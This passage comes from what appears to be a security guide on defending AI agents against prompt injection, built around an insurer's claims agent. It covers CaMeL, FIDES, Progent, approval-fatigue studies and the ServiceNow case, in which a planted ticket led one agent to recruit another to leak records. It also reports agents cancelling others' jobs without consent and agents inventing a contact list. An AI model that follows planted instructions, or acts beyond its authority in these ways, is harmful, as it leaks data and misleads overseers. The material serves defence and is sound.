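| Estimate → customer record → email to a stranger | The tool accepts a claim number and finds the address itself | The right customer gets a wrong or misleading message |
| Estimate → changed address → email | The connector becomes read-only, and staff make all changes | A fraudster persuades staff to change the address |
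| Estimate → customer record → repair firm | The agent can send only a form with the vehicle, damage and price | The form contains a false detail |
| Estimate or repair firm's reply → payment | A person approves payments above £1,000 | Smaller false invoices get through |
| Any document → memory → a later claim | Memory holds only dates and status codes | The agent records a wrong date |

### Cutting the paths

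*Splitting the agent* removes the most paths at once. One agent reads the estimate and has no other capability. It fills in a form with the registration number, standard codes for the parts and a price. A second agent handles the claim and never sees the document. The form must have no box for remarks, because an injected instruction could pass through it. An attacker can still make the first agent report a false price, but a dishonest claimant could do the same by typing a false price on the estimate. The split has a cost, since a person has to handle any estimate that does not fit the form. Replies from the repair firm need a similar form. (The section on CaMeL describes how software can enforce such a separation by tracking where data came from, and the section on ServiceNow covers boundaries between agents.)

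A single agent can also lose capabilities as it works. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet first, then loses outside communication before it opens internal systems. Outside communication must then stay off, because the untrusted text is still in the agent's context.

*Narrowing the recipients* also requires limiting what the messages can contain. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. Willison reports that a message could include an image from an outside website, and when the user opened the message, the request for the image could carry data to an attacker. The insurer's tool should send plain text and strip out any links the agent adds.

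Read-only access stops an agent from changing a record but not from leaking it, so the connector still needs its limit of one policyholder at a time.

### What national agencies say about privileges

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies argue that an agent's privileges determine how much risk it can introduce. They recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and separating agents that do different jobs. A central service should check an agent's authority on every request, and no agent should be able to increase its own privileges or write to the logs.

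The guidance also recommends *just-in-time credentials* for high-impact actions. These are access rights that the system grants when a task needs them and revokes as soon as the task ends. The insurer's agent would normally have no right to make payments. Once a claim passed its checks, the harness would request a credential for one payment of a fixed amount to one garage. If a different estimate contained a hidden instruction to make a payment, the agent would not have the access rights to carry it out.

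The agencies' suggestion to have several agents approve actions with moderate stakes is weaker than their other recommendations, because agreement between models can be poor evidence, as the section on LiteLLM explained. Fixed limits are therefore a better first control for payments.

### When to ask a person

Human approval is the usual safeguard when an agent needs all three of Meta's properties. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to limit how many actions need it. The system first blocks actions that are never acceptable, then automatically allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The designer sorts the actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be reversed.

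For the insurer, the first group includes adding a garage to the payment list and deleting a log, which the agent should never do. Looking up the open claim belongs in the second group. Payments above £1,000 and the first payment to a new garage need a person's approval. The agencies insist that designers or operators, not the agent, set these rules.

The number of requests matters too. Suppose the insurer handles 200 claims a day and the agent makes five requests about each. If a careful decision takes 33 seconds, the median in one of the studies below, deciding all 1,000 requests would take more than nine hours. Deciding one request for each of the 40 largest payments would take about 22 minutes.

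### Fatigue and automatic clicking

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one of the permission requests they saw with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic used these results to justify making that check the default. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. That may explain the low overall refusal rate, but it doesn't easily explain why refusals fell as the session went on.

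Similar changes appear in real work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in their earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones, and they wrote fewer comments. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those reports the actions were auto-approved, and in 31 the request did not make clear what would happen. Some reports involved both.

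Asking users to approve fewer actions may not be enough to make them catch the unwanted ones. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, for example by reading private messages. One group reviewed every action and blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. A second group first set general rules to allow, ask about or forbid each type of action. They saw about 40% fewer requests but blocked only 39.6% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Perhaps having set the rules made them more trusting of the requests they still saw. Yan added some participants to the second group without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

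Repeated approvals don't justify letting an agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people clicked through familiar requests out of habit, fatigue or time pressure. If the insurer's staff approve 200 payments in a row, the agent may be reliable, or nobody may be reading the requests.

### How to word an approval request

People do reject requests when the question is meaningful. Anthropic's users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents. An approval request should therefore describe the outcome rather than the command.

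*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

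| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the last step is uncertain. Its estimated effect was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even the best version let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

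Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the user's original restriction, showing the exact action, stating its combined effect with earlier steps, and linking each claim to evidence. The facts should come from a trusted record of events, because an agent that an attacker has misled may describe its own action misleadingly. The insurer could replace "Allow the agent to use the payment tool?" with this:

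> Pay £1,640 to Hillside Garage for claim 4471? The garage first quoted £940. The agent accepted the higher price after a message from the garage's agent at 14:02. Your rule: "Query any increase above 20%." We probably cannot get this money back. [Read the message] [See both quotes]

The approval should cover only that payment. If the amount or the garage changes afterwards, the payment tool should refuse the payment and the harness should ask for approval again.

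The insurer should also test the people who approve payments. It can occasionally insert a false request that breaks an obvious rule, with the payment disabled, and count how many people refuse it. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals. If staff still miss most of the false requests, the insurer should lower the payment limit, because their approval provides little protection.

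## Enforcing boundaries outside the model: CaMeL

A fixed rule inside one tool, such as requiring an email tool to look up the customer's address itself, protects only that tool. CaMeL protects a whole task by having software outside the model record where each piece of data came from and check that record before every tool call. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the design.

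### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, and *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains both. In this pattern, a *privileged* model plans the tool calls from the user's request but never sees an email, document or web page. A *quarantined* model reads that material but has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or a summary. An instruction hidden in a document therefore cannot add a step to the plan.

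Debenedetti and colleagues found a weakness in the pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes replaces the address with their own. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes this gap with a third part, an *interpreter*, which is ordinary software. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python, and the interpreter runs it. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as a Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then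 allows or denies the call.

### One request at the insurer

Suppose the insurer's email tool still accepts any address, and a claims handler types: "Email the customer on claim 4471 a summary of the repair estimate." The privileged model sees only this sentence and the descriptions of the tools. It writes:

```
customer = get_customer(claim=4471)
estimate = read_estimate(claim=4471)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this estimate", estimate)
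send_email(to=customer.email, body=summary)
```

The interpreter labels the address as coming from the contact field of the customer database, which only staff can edit. It labels the estimate as an outsider's upload, and the summary inherits that label. The insurer's policy for `send_email` has two conditions:

1. The recipient's address must come from the contact field for the claim that the handler named.
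2. The recipient must be allowed to read everything in the message.

If either condition fails, the interpreter refuses the call.

Now suppose the PDF contains hidden instructions to send the customer's full record to a stranger. The quarantined model may follow them, but it has no email tool, and the program has no line that sends the record anywhere. At worst, the right customer receives a strange or misleading summary.

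The policy matters when the handler asks for something riskier, such as "Use the new email address on the estimate." The privileged model writes a program that has the quarantined model extract the address from the PDF. If a fraudster planted that address, the program tries to call `send_email` with the fraudster as the recipient. The interpreter traces the address to the upload and blocks the call.

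It would also block a genuine new address, because a label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. The handler would have to confirm the change with the customer and update the database first.

The insurer also has to label the database field by field. Customers can write claim notes, so if the insurer marked the whole database as trusted, an address in a note would pass the policy. The insurer can take these labels from the record of who can write what, described in the section on the GitHub leak.

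### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo tests agents in simulated offices, bank accounts, Slack workspaces and travel bookings. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve by planting text in tool results. It scores each defence separately on how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested an undefended agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. It completed 83% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, and 58% of attacks succeeded. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results and cite the published figures of 54% of tasks completed and no successful attacks. Under attack, the undefended agent completed 50% of its tasks, slightly fewer than CaMeL. CaMeL therefore reduces usefulness most when there is no attack, which is the case for most of a deployer's working days.

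Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL also uses 2.82 times the usual input tokens and 2.73 times the usual output tokens on the median task. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is significantly slower than simple filters because the model has to write a program instead of choosing one tool.

Much of the lost usefulness comes from the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other when the policies were off, but 37.5% with either model when they were on.

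The banking test also shows how much protection the policies add. In 97 of its 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that the plan would never contain, so separating the two models is usually enough to stop the attack. Across all the runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without policies and none of 588 succeeded with them.

Two of those five successes came from a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, which gave control back to whoever wrote the file. A deployer that switched off the policies because the separation seemed sufficient would be exposed to plans like this one.

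### What later work has changed

CaMeL reduces task completion less for more capable models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks without any policies. CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

The same improvement has made AgentDojo too easy. In a version of the test that divides the tools among several agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that every model it tested resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack suite with no policies in force. It also notes that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. A perfect score on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who keeps trying. Such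 attackers are the best remaining argument for CaMeL, because its interpreter blocks an address from an untrusted PDF whether or not any model recognises the attack.

CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents a CaMeL system each and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction. A second put the summary into its message to the third. The third agent's privileged model treated the whole message as a user's request, so it also emailed the data to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter keep them apart. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks on such groups succeeded, averaged over the five models. With a separate CaMeL system for each agent, the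 figure was 0.2%, and with the fix it was zero. The insurer should likewise pass anything from the repair firm's agent to its own agent as data.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can fail to track a secret when a program reveals it through which branch it takes. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program leaves the flag unchanged, so the flag keeps its public label even though it now reveals something about the balance. An outsider would find this hard to exploit, because only the user's request reaches the model that writes the program. Still, the flaw shows that a hand-built interpreter needs testing like any other security software.

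Their own replacement has a machine-checked proof that its label tracking is sound. It also lets the planning model declare, before the agent reads anything, that the agent may trust a particular file for a particular purpose. An agent built this way completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. The improvement depends on the planning model using these declarations sparingly.

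Another weakness of CaMeL is that it checks one call at a time while the program is running. An extension by Nikolaou and colleagues examines the whole plan first. If a rule forbids disconnecting a computer without approval and the plan has no approval step, the extension rejects the plan before any tool runs and shows the model what to repair. The insurer could use the same method to require a policy lookup before every payment.

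### Labels, task permissions and exact approvals

CaMeL's privileged model must plan everything in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps the labels but lets the agent plan one step at a time. When a tool returns data less trusted than the conversation so far, the software hides it behind a variable name. The agent can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the agent needs information about them, a quarantined model can answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no.

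Costa and colleagues suggest two rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to the decision, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. On average, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used a reasoning model.

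A deployer may choose to trust a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted document because an attacker can influence only one bit of information. This sensibly limits injected commands, but one wrong "yes" to "Is this damage covered?" could still cost the insurer £1,900. FIDES also does not prevent an observer from inferring something from the sequence of tools the agent uses. Many tools come without labels, but *APPA* (2026) describes a way to enforce flow rules while some are still unlabelled.

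In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a new permission policy for each task. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading other messages and posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy. Software compares the old and new permissions mathematically, applies any change that only narrows them, and holds any change that widens them until it is approved. If another email told the agent to forward the inbox, the agent would need permission to send email, which would require another approval.

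On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval. Deployers avoid most of the policy writing, but an attack can still succeed if the initial policy is too permissive or someone carelessly approves an update.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) proposes a system that protects against changes after approval. The agent sees a reference number and a short summary of a sensitive document, but not the document itself. When the agent tries to email the document, a policy engine approves one exact request, including the recipient and the document version. A separate program, the only one that can send email, checks that nothing has changed. The insurer could use this design to enforce its rule that an approval covers only one payment. In tests with a small model, the attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, but task completion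 also fell, from 70% to 61%.

Rules that check each action separately can also miss harm that builds up over many actions. In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) submitted 500 individually valid financial requests. A system that judged each request separately approved all 500, while one that also considered the agent's recent history approved two, then began referring requests for review and later refusing them. This is one developer's test of a draft standard, but the same problem could occur at the insurer. A rule that sends payments above £1,000 to a person would let through any number of £950 payments unless the payment company also enforces a limit on the daily total.

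### Containers for tool servers

All of these systems check what the agent asks a tool to do, but they do not control what the tool's code does afterwards. A *container* can limit that code by running it with a restricted view of the computer's files and its own network rules. The Frontier Model Forum counts such limits among the core deterministic controls. Badhe and colleagues mention AgentBound as an early system for managing the permissions and isolation of agents' tools.

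The insurer should give each tool server a separate container. The PDF skill's container can enforce the file and network limits from its audit. The email server holds only its own email key and can connect only to the email provider. If either package contains malware like LiteLLM's, the malware will have no other keys to steal and won't be able to contact the attacker's server.

The container would not have stopped postmark-mcp, though, because the malicious version added a hidden recipient to messages it was already allowed to send. CaMeL would not have stopped it either, because the agent's request named the right customer and the tool added the hidden recipient after the interpreter had approved the call. To catch this, the insurer would need a recipient check at the email provider or in a separate program that sends the mail. Containers also can't restrict the customer-database connector,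 which runs on its supplier's servers, and a flaw in the operating system that containers share may let a malicious program escape.

| Design | Who writes the rules | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The deployer, for each tool | False content in a permitted call, or a tool that misbehaves after approval |
| FIDES | The deployer, who also labels the data sources | False content, or inferences from the agent's choice of tools |
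| Progent | A model, for each task; an approver decides on any widening | Harm within the permissions, or a bad approval |
| SecureClaw | The deployer, in a central policy engine | A wrong action that the rules allow, or a takeover of its trusted programs |
| Containers | The deployer's engineers, for each tool server | Misuse of a permitted connection, or anything on a supplier's servers |

### Objections to CaMeL

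The most practical objection is that policies take a lot of work. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain them, and that users get tired of approving exceptions. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that makes ordinary users think about security policies. Tests on AgentDojo don't measure this burden. *CapLite* (2026), for instance, reran CaMeL with policies its designers had already written for each suite. The deployer also has to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model must write code to handle that output without access to it.

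For the insurer, this work is manageable. Its claims agent has about half a dozen tools and performs the same few tasks every day, so a policy written once would apply to thousands of claims. A company that gives all its employees a general assistant with 50 connectors would have to write far more rules, and would find it much harder to predict what they will ask for.

General assistants also raise the second objection, that many useful tasks do not fit a plan made in advance. If a user says "Do the tasks on my to-do list that are due today," nobody can plan the steps without first reading the list. The paper that Willison (2025) discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* openly accepts this limitation, since its patterns deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

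The difficulty is greatest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write plans with branches for whatever the screen might show. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. So the method can work, but few companies would accept that loss for everyday office work. They would do better to use CaMeL for fixed, high-risk procedures and give their flexible agents no access to payments or customer records.

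The third objection is the most serious for the insurer, because better planning will not remove it. An attacker can mislead an agent without making it do anything forbidden. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

In one task in the AgentDojo banking suite, the agent has to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues found that this attack accounted for both successes against their own agent, and CaMeL's designers had already excluded it from what CaMeL is meant to stop. A label-based system can refuse to use the file or trust its contents, but it cannot determine whether the bill is genuine.

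The insurer faces the same choice with an inflated repair estimate. CaMeL can ensure that the estimate affects only the price on one claim, but the insurer still needs a fraud check or a claims handler to determine whether that price is right.

### Filters as a second layer

Filters and classifiers can examine the content that these rules ignore. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simple filter that uses a second model to remove suspicious instructions from each tool's output before the agent reads it. No AgentDojo attack succeeded, and the agent completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 54% for CaMeL, so a deployer choosing on these figures alone would pick the filter.

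The attacks in AgentDojo did not adapt to the filter, however, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves call the attacks in existing tests weak. Attackers who can adjust their text to a particular filter or classifier usually find a way past it. Filters also vary widely in quality. An older injection detector in the same study let through 8% of attacks and reduced task completion to 41%.

A filter is still worth using alongside enforced rules. It stops many crude attacks with little effort, and it may catch a misleading document that would otherwise affect a permitted action. It can also alert the deployer to an attack that the rules would have blocked silently. For example, hidden white text in a repair estimate is a reason to investigate the claim, even if the interpreter would have refused every instruction in the text.

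The insurer should run the filter before the quarantined model reads an estimate and send anything it flags to a claims handler. An estimate that passes should keep its untrusted label, so an attacker who gets past the filter still faces the same policy at the email and payment tools.

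## Trust between agents and between organisations: ServiceNow Now Assist

The insurer split its claims agent so that the part reading a stranger's PDF has no access to customer records. This works only if the reading agent cannot ask a more powerful agent to act for it. On ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to run help desks and other internal services, agents could make such requests by default. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni publicised a test in which an agent meant to sort help-desk tickets got another agent to copy a confidential record.

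### How one agent recruited another

Now Assist is ServiceNow's set of AI agents. If one of them cannot finish a task, a background program looks for another agent that can help and passes the work on, even if no engineer has linked the two. AppOmni traced this to three defaults: the available language models supported discovery, agents deployed to the same chat channel joined the same team, and agents became discoverable when published. Administrators often did not realise that their agents formed a team.

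AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello created an account that could file tickets but not read other people's. He used it to file a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it. When an administrator asked the sorting agent to handle the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and called on a second agent, which could read and edit records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into Costello's ticket, where he could read it. In other tests, agents gave an attacker's account administrator rights and emailed records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

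The attack worked because the agents used the administrator's authority to carry out the attacker's request. By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of whoever starts the interaction. The administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket, so the access check passed, but nothing checked whether the administrator had asked for it. Reid and colleagues classify this as the confused deputy problem between agents, because the receiving agent treats the request as already authorised.

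ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello likewise told The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". On 19 November, AppOmni (2025) announced a product to detect such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but any customer can check these settings for itself.

### Settings that limit recruitment

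AppOmni's main advice is to separate agents into teams by task. An agent that reads tickets from the public should not share a team with one that can edit any record. An attacker can then still misuse anything the team can do, but cannot reach the company's other agents.

It also recommends *supervised mode*, in which a person approves each use of a tool that can change records or send email. A separate setting can override this, letting an agent run all its tools without supervision if even one of them is autonomous. It is off by default and should stay off. Supervision might have worked in Costello's test, because a request to open an unrelated ticket looks odd. But putting agents in separate teams should come first, because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

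### Passing authority along a chain

Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a common weakness in systems where agents call other agents. Each agent logs in with its own fixed credential, and its requests carry no information about the user it is acting for. The tool at the end of the chain may accept a shared key with broad access, so it cannot identify whose request it is carrying out.

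Red Hat's remedy is *token exchange*, an extension of the OAuth standard. Before an agent calls another agent or a tool, it presents its current token to the organisation's identity service and asks for a new one. The new token names both the original user and the agent acting for that user. It works only for the next agent or tool, carries fewer rights and expires sooner. The identity service must refuse any request for more rights than the current token carries.

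Limiting the token to the rights the task needed would have stopped the ServiceNow attack. A token for sorting one ticket would let its holder only read that ticket and set its category, whoever had started the task. Keeping the user's identity would not have been enough by itself, because the user was an administrator.

Rights can also change while a task is running. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who mistakenly authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The remedy is for the agent to check its authority again immediately before every consequential action.

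Suppose one of the insurer's claims handlers asks for claim 5206 to be settled, and the repair costs £780. The insurer has put payments in a third agent, and the chain looks like this:

| Who acts | On whose behalf | What the token allows | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Her own | Her 60 open claims, and payments up to £2,000 | Her shift |
| Claims agent | The handler's | Claim 5206, and one payment of up to £1,000 | One hour |
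| Reading agent | The handler's, at the claims agent's request | One uploaded estimate | Two minutes |
| Payment agent | The handler's, at the claims agent's request | One payment of £780 to Hillside Garage | Five minutes |

If the estimate contains an instruction to pay someone else, the reading agent cannot act on it, because the payment agent will not accept the reading agent's token. A misled claims agent is more dangerous because it could request a payment of £1,000 to the wrong garage. When the harness requests the last token, it should take the amount and payee from the approved claim record so that the claims agent cannot choose them.

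The harness should log every handoff, including the handler's name, the two agents involved, the rights granted, the data passed and the result. If the insurer runs 20 copies of the claims agent, each needs its own identifier. Reid and colleagues also suggest logging how the receiving agent interpreted the data it received. An investigator could then tell whether a wrong price came from the estimate, a misreading or a later change. When someone stops the claims agent, the harness must also stop any agents that the claims agent started, which could otherwise keep running unnoticed. Short-lived tokens limit the damage if the harness misses one of them.

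### When no agent checks the whole task

When agents have narrow roles, each may do its own part correctly while none checks the result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, running each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

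Programs built by teams caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview (the most capable model in the study), about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, in a second task, which was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. A deployer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing a single agent, or even by testing the same team on a different task.

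Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours.

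| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Single agent | +24 points |
| Team with a group chat | +13 points (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety specification | +15 points |
| Team with a safety lead | +26 points |
| Team with both a specification and a lead | +32 points |

The safety lead was one of the coders, was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Nor did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

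Combining a lead with a specification was the most reliable arrangement in both software tasks, but it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task. The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is also weaker in the news task. All the models came from one company.

The insurer should put one agent or employee in charge of checking complete claims, from estimate to payment, against a written list of unacceptable outcomes. It should hesitate to copy the lead's permission to change anything, because an attacker who misled such an agent would control the whole system. A safer version could read each claim's record and block payments, but not make or alter them. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead with such limited powers, so the insurer would have to test one with invented claims.

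### Three tiers of governance

The insurer can assign these duties because it controls all the agents in the chain. Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute in August 2026, sort interactions between agents into three tiers by the rules the agents' owners share. Failures from each tier carry over into the next, where the deployer has less power to prevent them.

| Tier | Main failures it adds | Main controls | Who can apply them |
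|---|---|---|---|
| **Singular:** one organisation governs every agent | Misunderstood handoffs, spreading errors, leaks between users, misused authority | Fixed message formats, shrinking rights, complete logs, tests of the whole system | The deployer |
| **Federated:** several organisations follow agreed rules | Conflicting definitions, deceptive bargaining, price collusion, unauthorised deals, logs that do not join up | Shared vocabulary and identity, signed logs, time to cancel, joint tests, dispute procedures | Each deployer for its own agents; the parties together, or a platform operator, for the rest |
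| **Open:** no shared authority | Fake identities, manipulated reputations, poisoned public tools, agents that nobody can shut down | Narrow tasks, distrust of all outside input, spending limits, voluntary identity standards | The deployer for its own agents; standards bodies and public infrastructure for the rest |

If a company connects only its own agents, Now Assist belongs in the singular tier because the company decides what the agents may do, even though ServiceNow supplies them. Controlling all the agents does not prevent failures. In a public experiment called AI Village, one agent invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked another agent to find the list, the second agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Four agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label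 recording who had created the file, and from what evidence, would have made the mistake easier to spot.

In the federated tier, agents can misunderstand each other even when they use a fixed message format. The insurer's agent might send "approved" to mean that the price is acceptable, while the garage's agent takes it as permission to order parts. The two firms' interests may also conflict. Several garages' pricing agents could learn that undercutting one another lowers all the garages' profits, and settle on high prices without exchanging a message. The insurer could not detect this from its conversation with any one garage, but it could look for it by comparing prices across all of them.

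In the open tier, a deployer may not know how many parties it is dealing with. Researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. Good reviews from other agents mean little if one person can create a thousand reviewers. According to Reid and colleagues, a deployer can either restrict its agent to a narrow task or give it more freedom and rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. Much of the infrastructure for the second option does not exist yet, so the insurer should choose the first.

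One system can include links from several tiers. The insurer's own agents are in the singular tier, but a customer may use a personal agent to upload an estimate and answer questions. The insurer may have tested that channel only with people. The insurer should apply the open tier's rules to that link unless the customer has logged in and can be relied on to follow agreed terms.

### Separate agents for separate users

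Agents can also produce poor results when their users want different things, even if none of them is malicious. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with five models in 77 scenarios where several people needed something from a shared resource that could not satisfy them all. It compared one coordinating agent that served everyone with teams of agents, one per person, that could message each other.

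These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings:

| Shared resource | What counted as success | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | Value of changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with patients' details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

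In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One person made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator's final booking met the request about twice as often as the teams' bookings did.

The causes differed. With the computing budget, many agents in large groups did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Some models' agents also cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent. Among the personal assistants, the special request had nearly always been sent to the agent that made the booking, but in a third to a half of cases it had not yet reached that agent's working context when the agent booked.

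A simple rule in the booking tool helped with this last problem by blocking each booking until the agent had read all its messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 attempts, 73% respected the request with this rule, compared with 46% without any change. Letting only a lead agent make the booking raised the figure to just 47%, although a lead did help with the computing budget.

The researchers chose situations with scarce resources, so these figures do not apply to all work by separate agents. In the clinic, the gap was much smaller for three of the five models when each patient gave all the details in one call. Still, if several of the insurer's agents need the same few damage inspectors, the insurer should have one scheduler assign the appointments. It cannot use a single agent this way with the repair firm, which would not want the insurer's agent to negotiate for both sides.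 The unread-message rule does apply between the two companies. The payment tool should block payment while a message from the garage about that claim is unread, because the message may contain a corrected invoice.

### An agreement with the repair firm

If the insurer's contract with the repair firm covers only prices and workmanship, the exchange between their agents is effectively in the open tier. To move it into the federated tier, the firms need rules that cover the agents themselves. They could agree on these terms, adjusting the numbers to the business they do:

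1. **Identity.** Each agent signs its messages with a key registered to its firm. Each firm names an employee who is responsible for its agent, reports a stolen key within an hour, and gives a week's notice before changing the agent's model or supplier.
2. **Permitted messages.** The agents may exchange only estimates, questions from a fixed list, price acceptances, completion notices and invoices. Every message is a form without links or free text. "Accepted" means that the insurer agrees to the stated price and the garage may start work. Any other matter goes to a person.
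3. **Rate and value.** The agents may exchange up to 20 messages per claim and agree up to £10,000 of repairs a day. A price above £1,000 is not binding until an insurance employee confirms it. Either firm can cancel any acceptance within two working hours, and the garage does not order parts before then.
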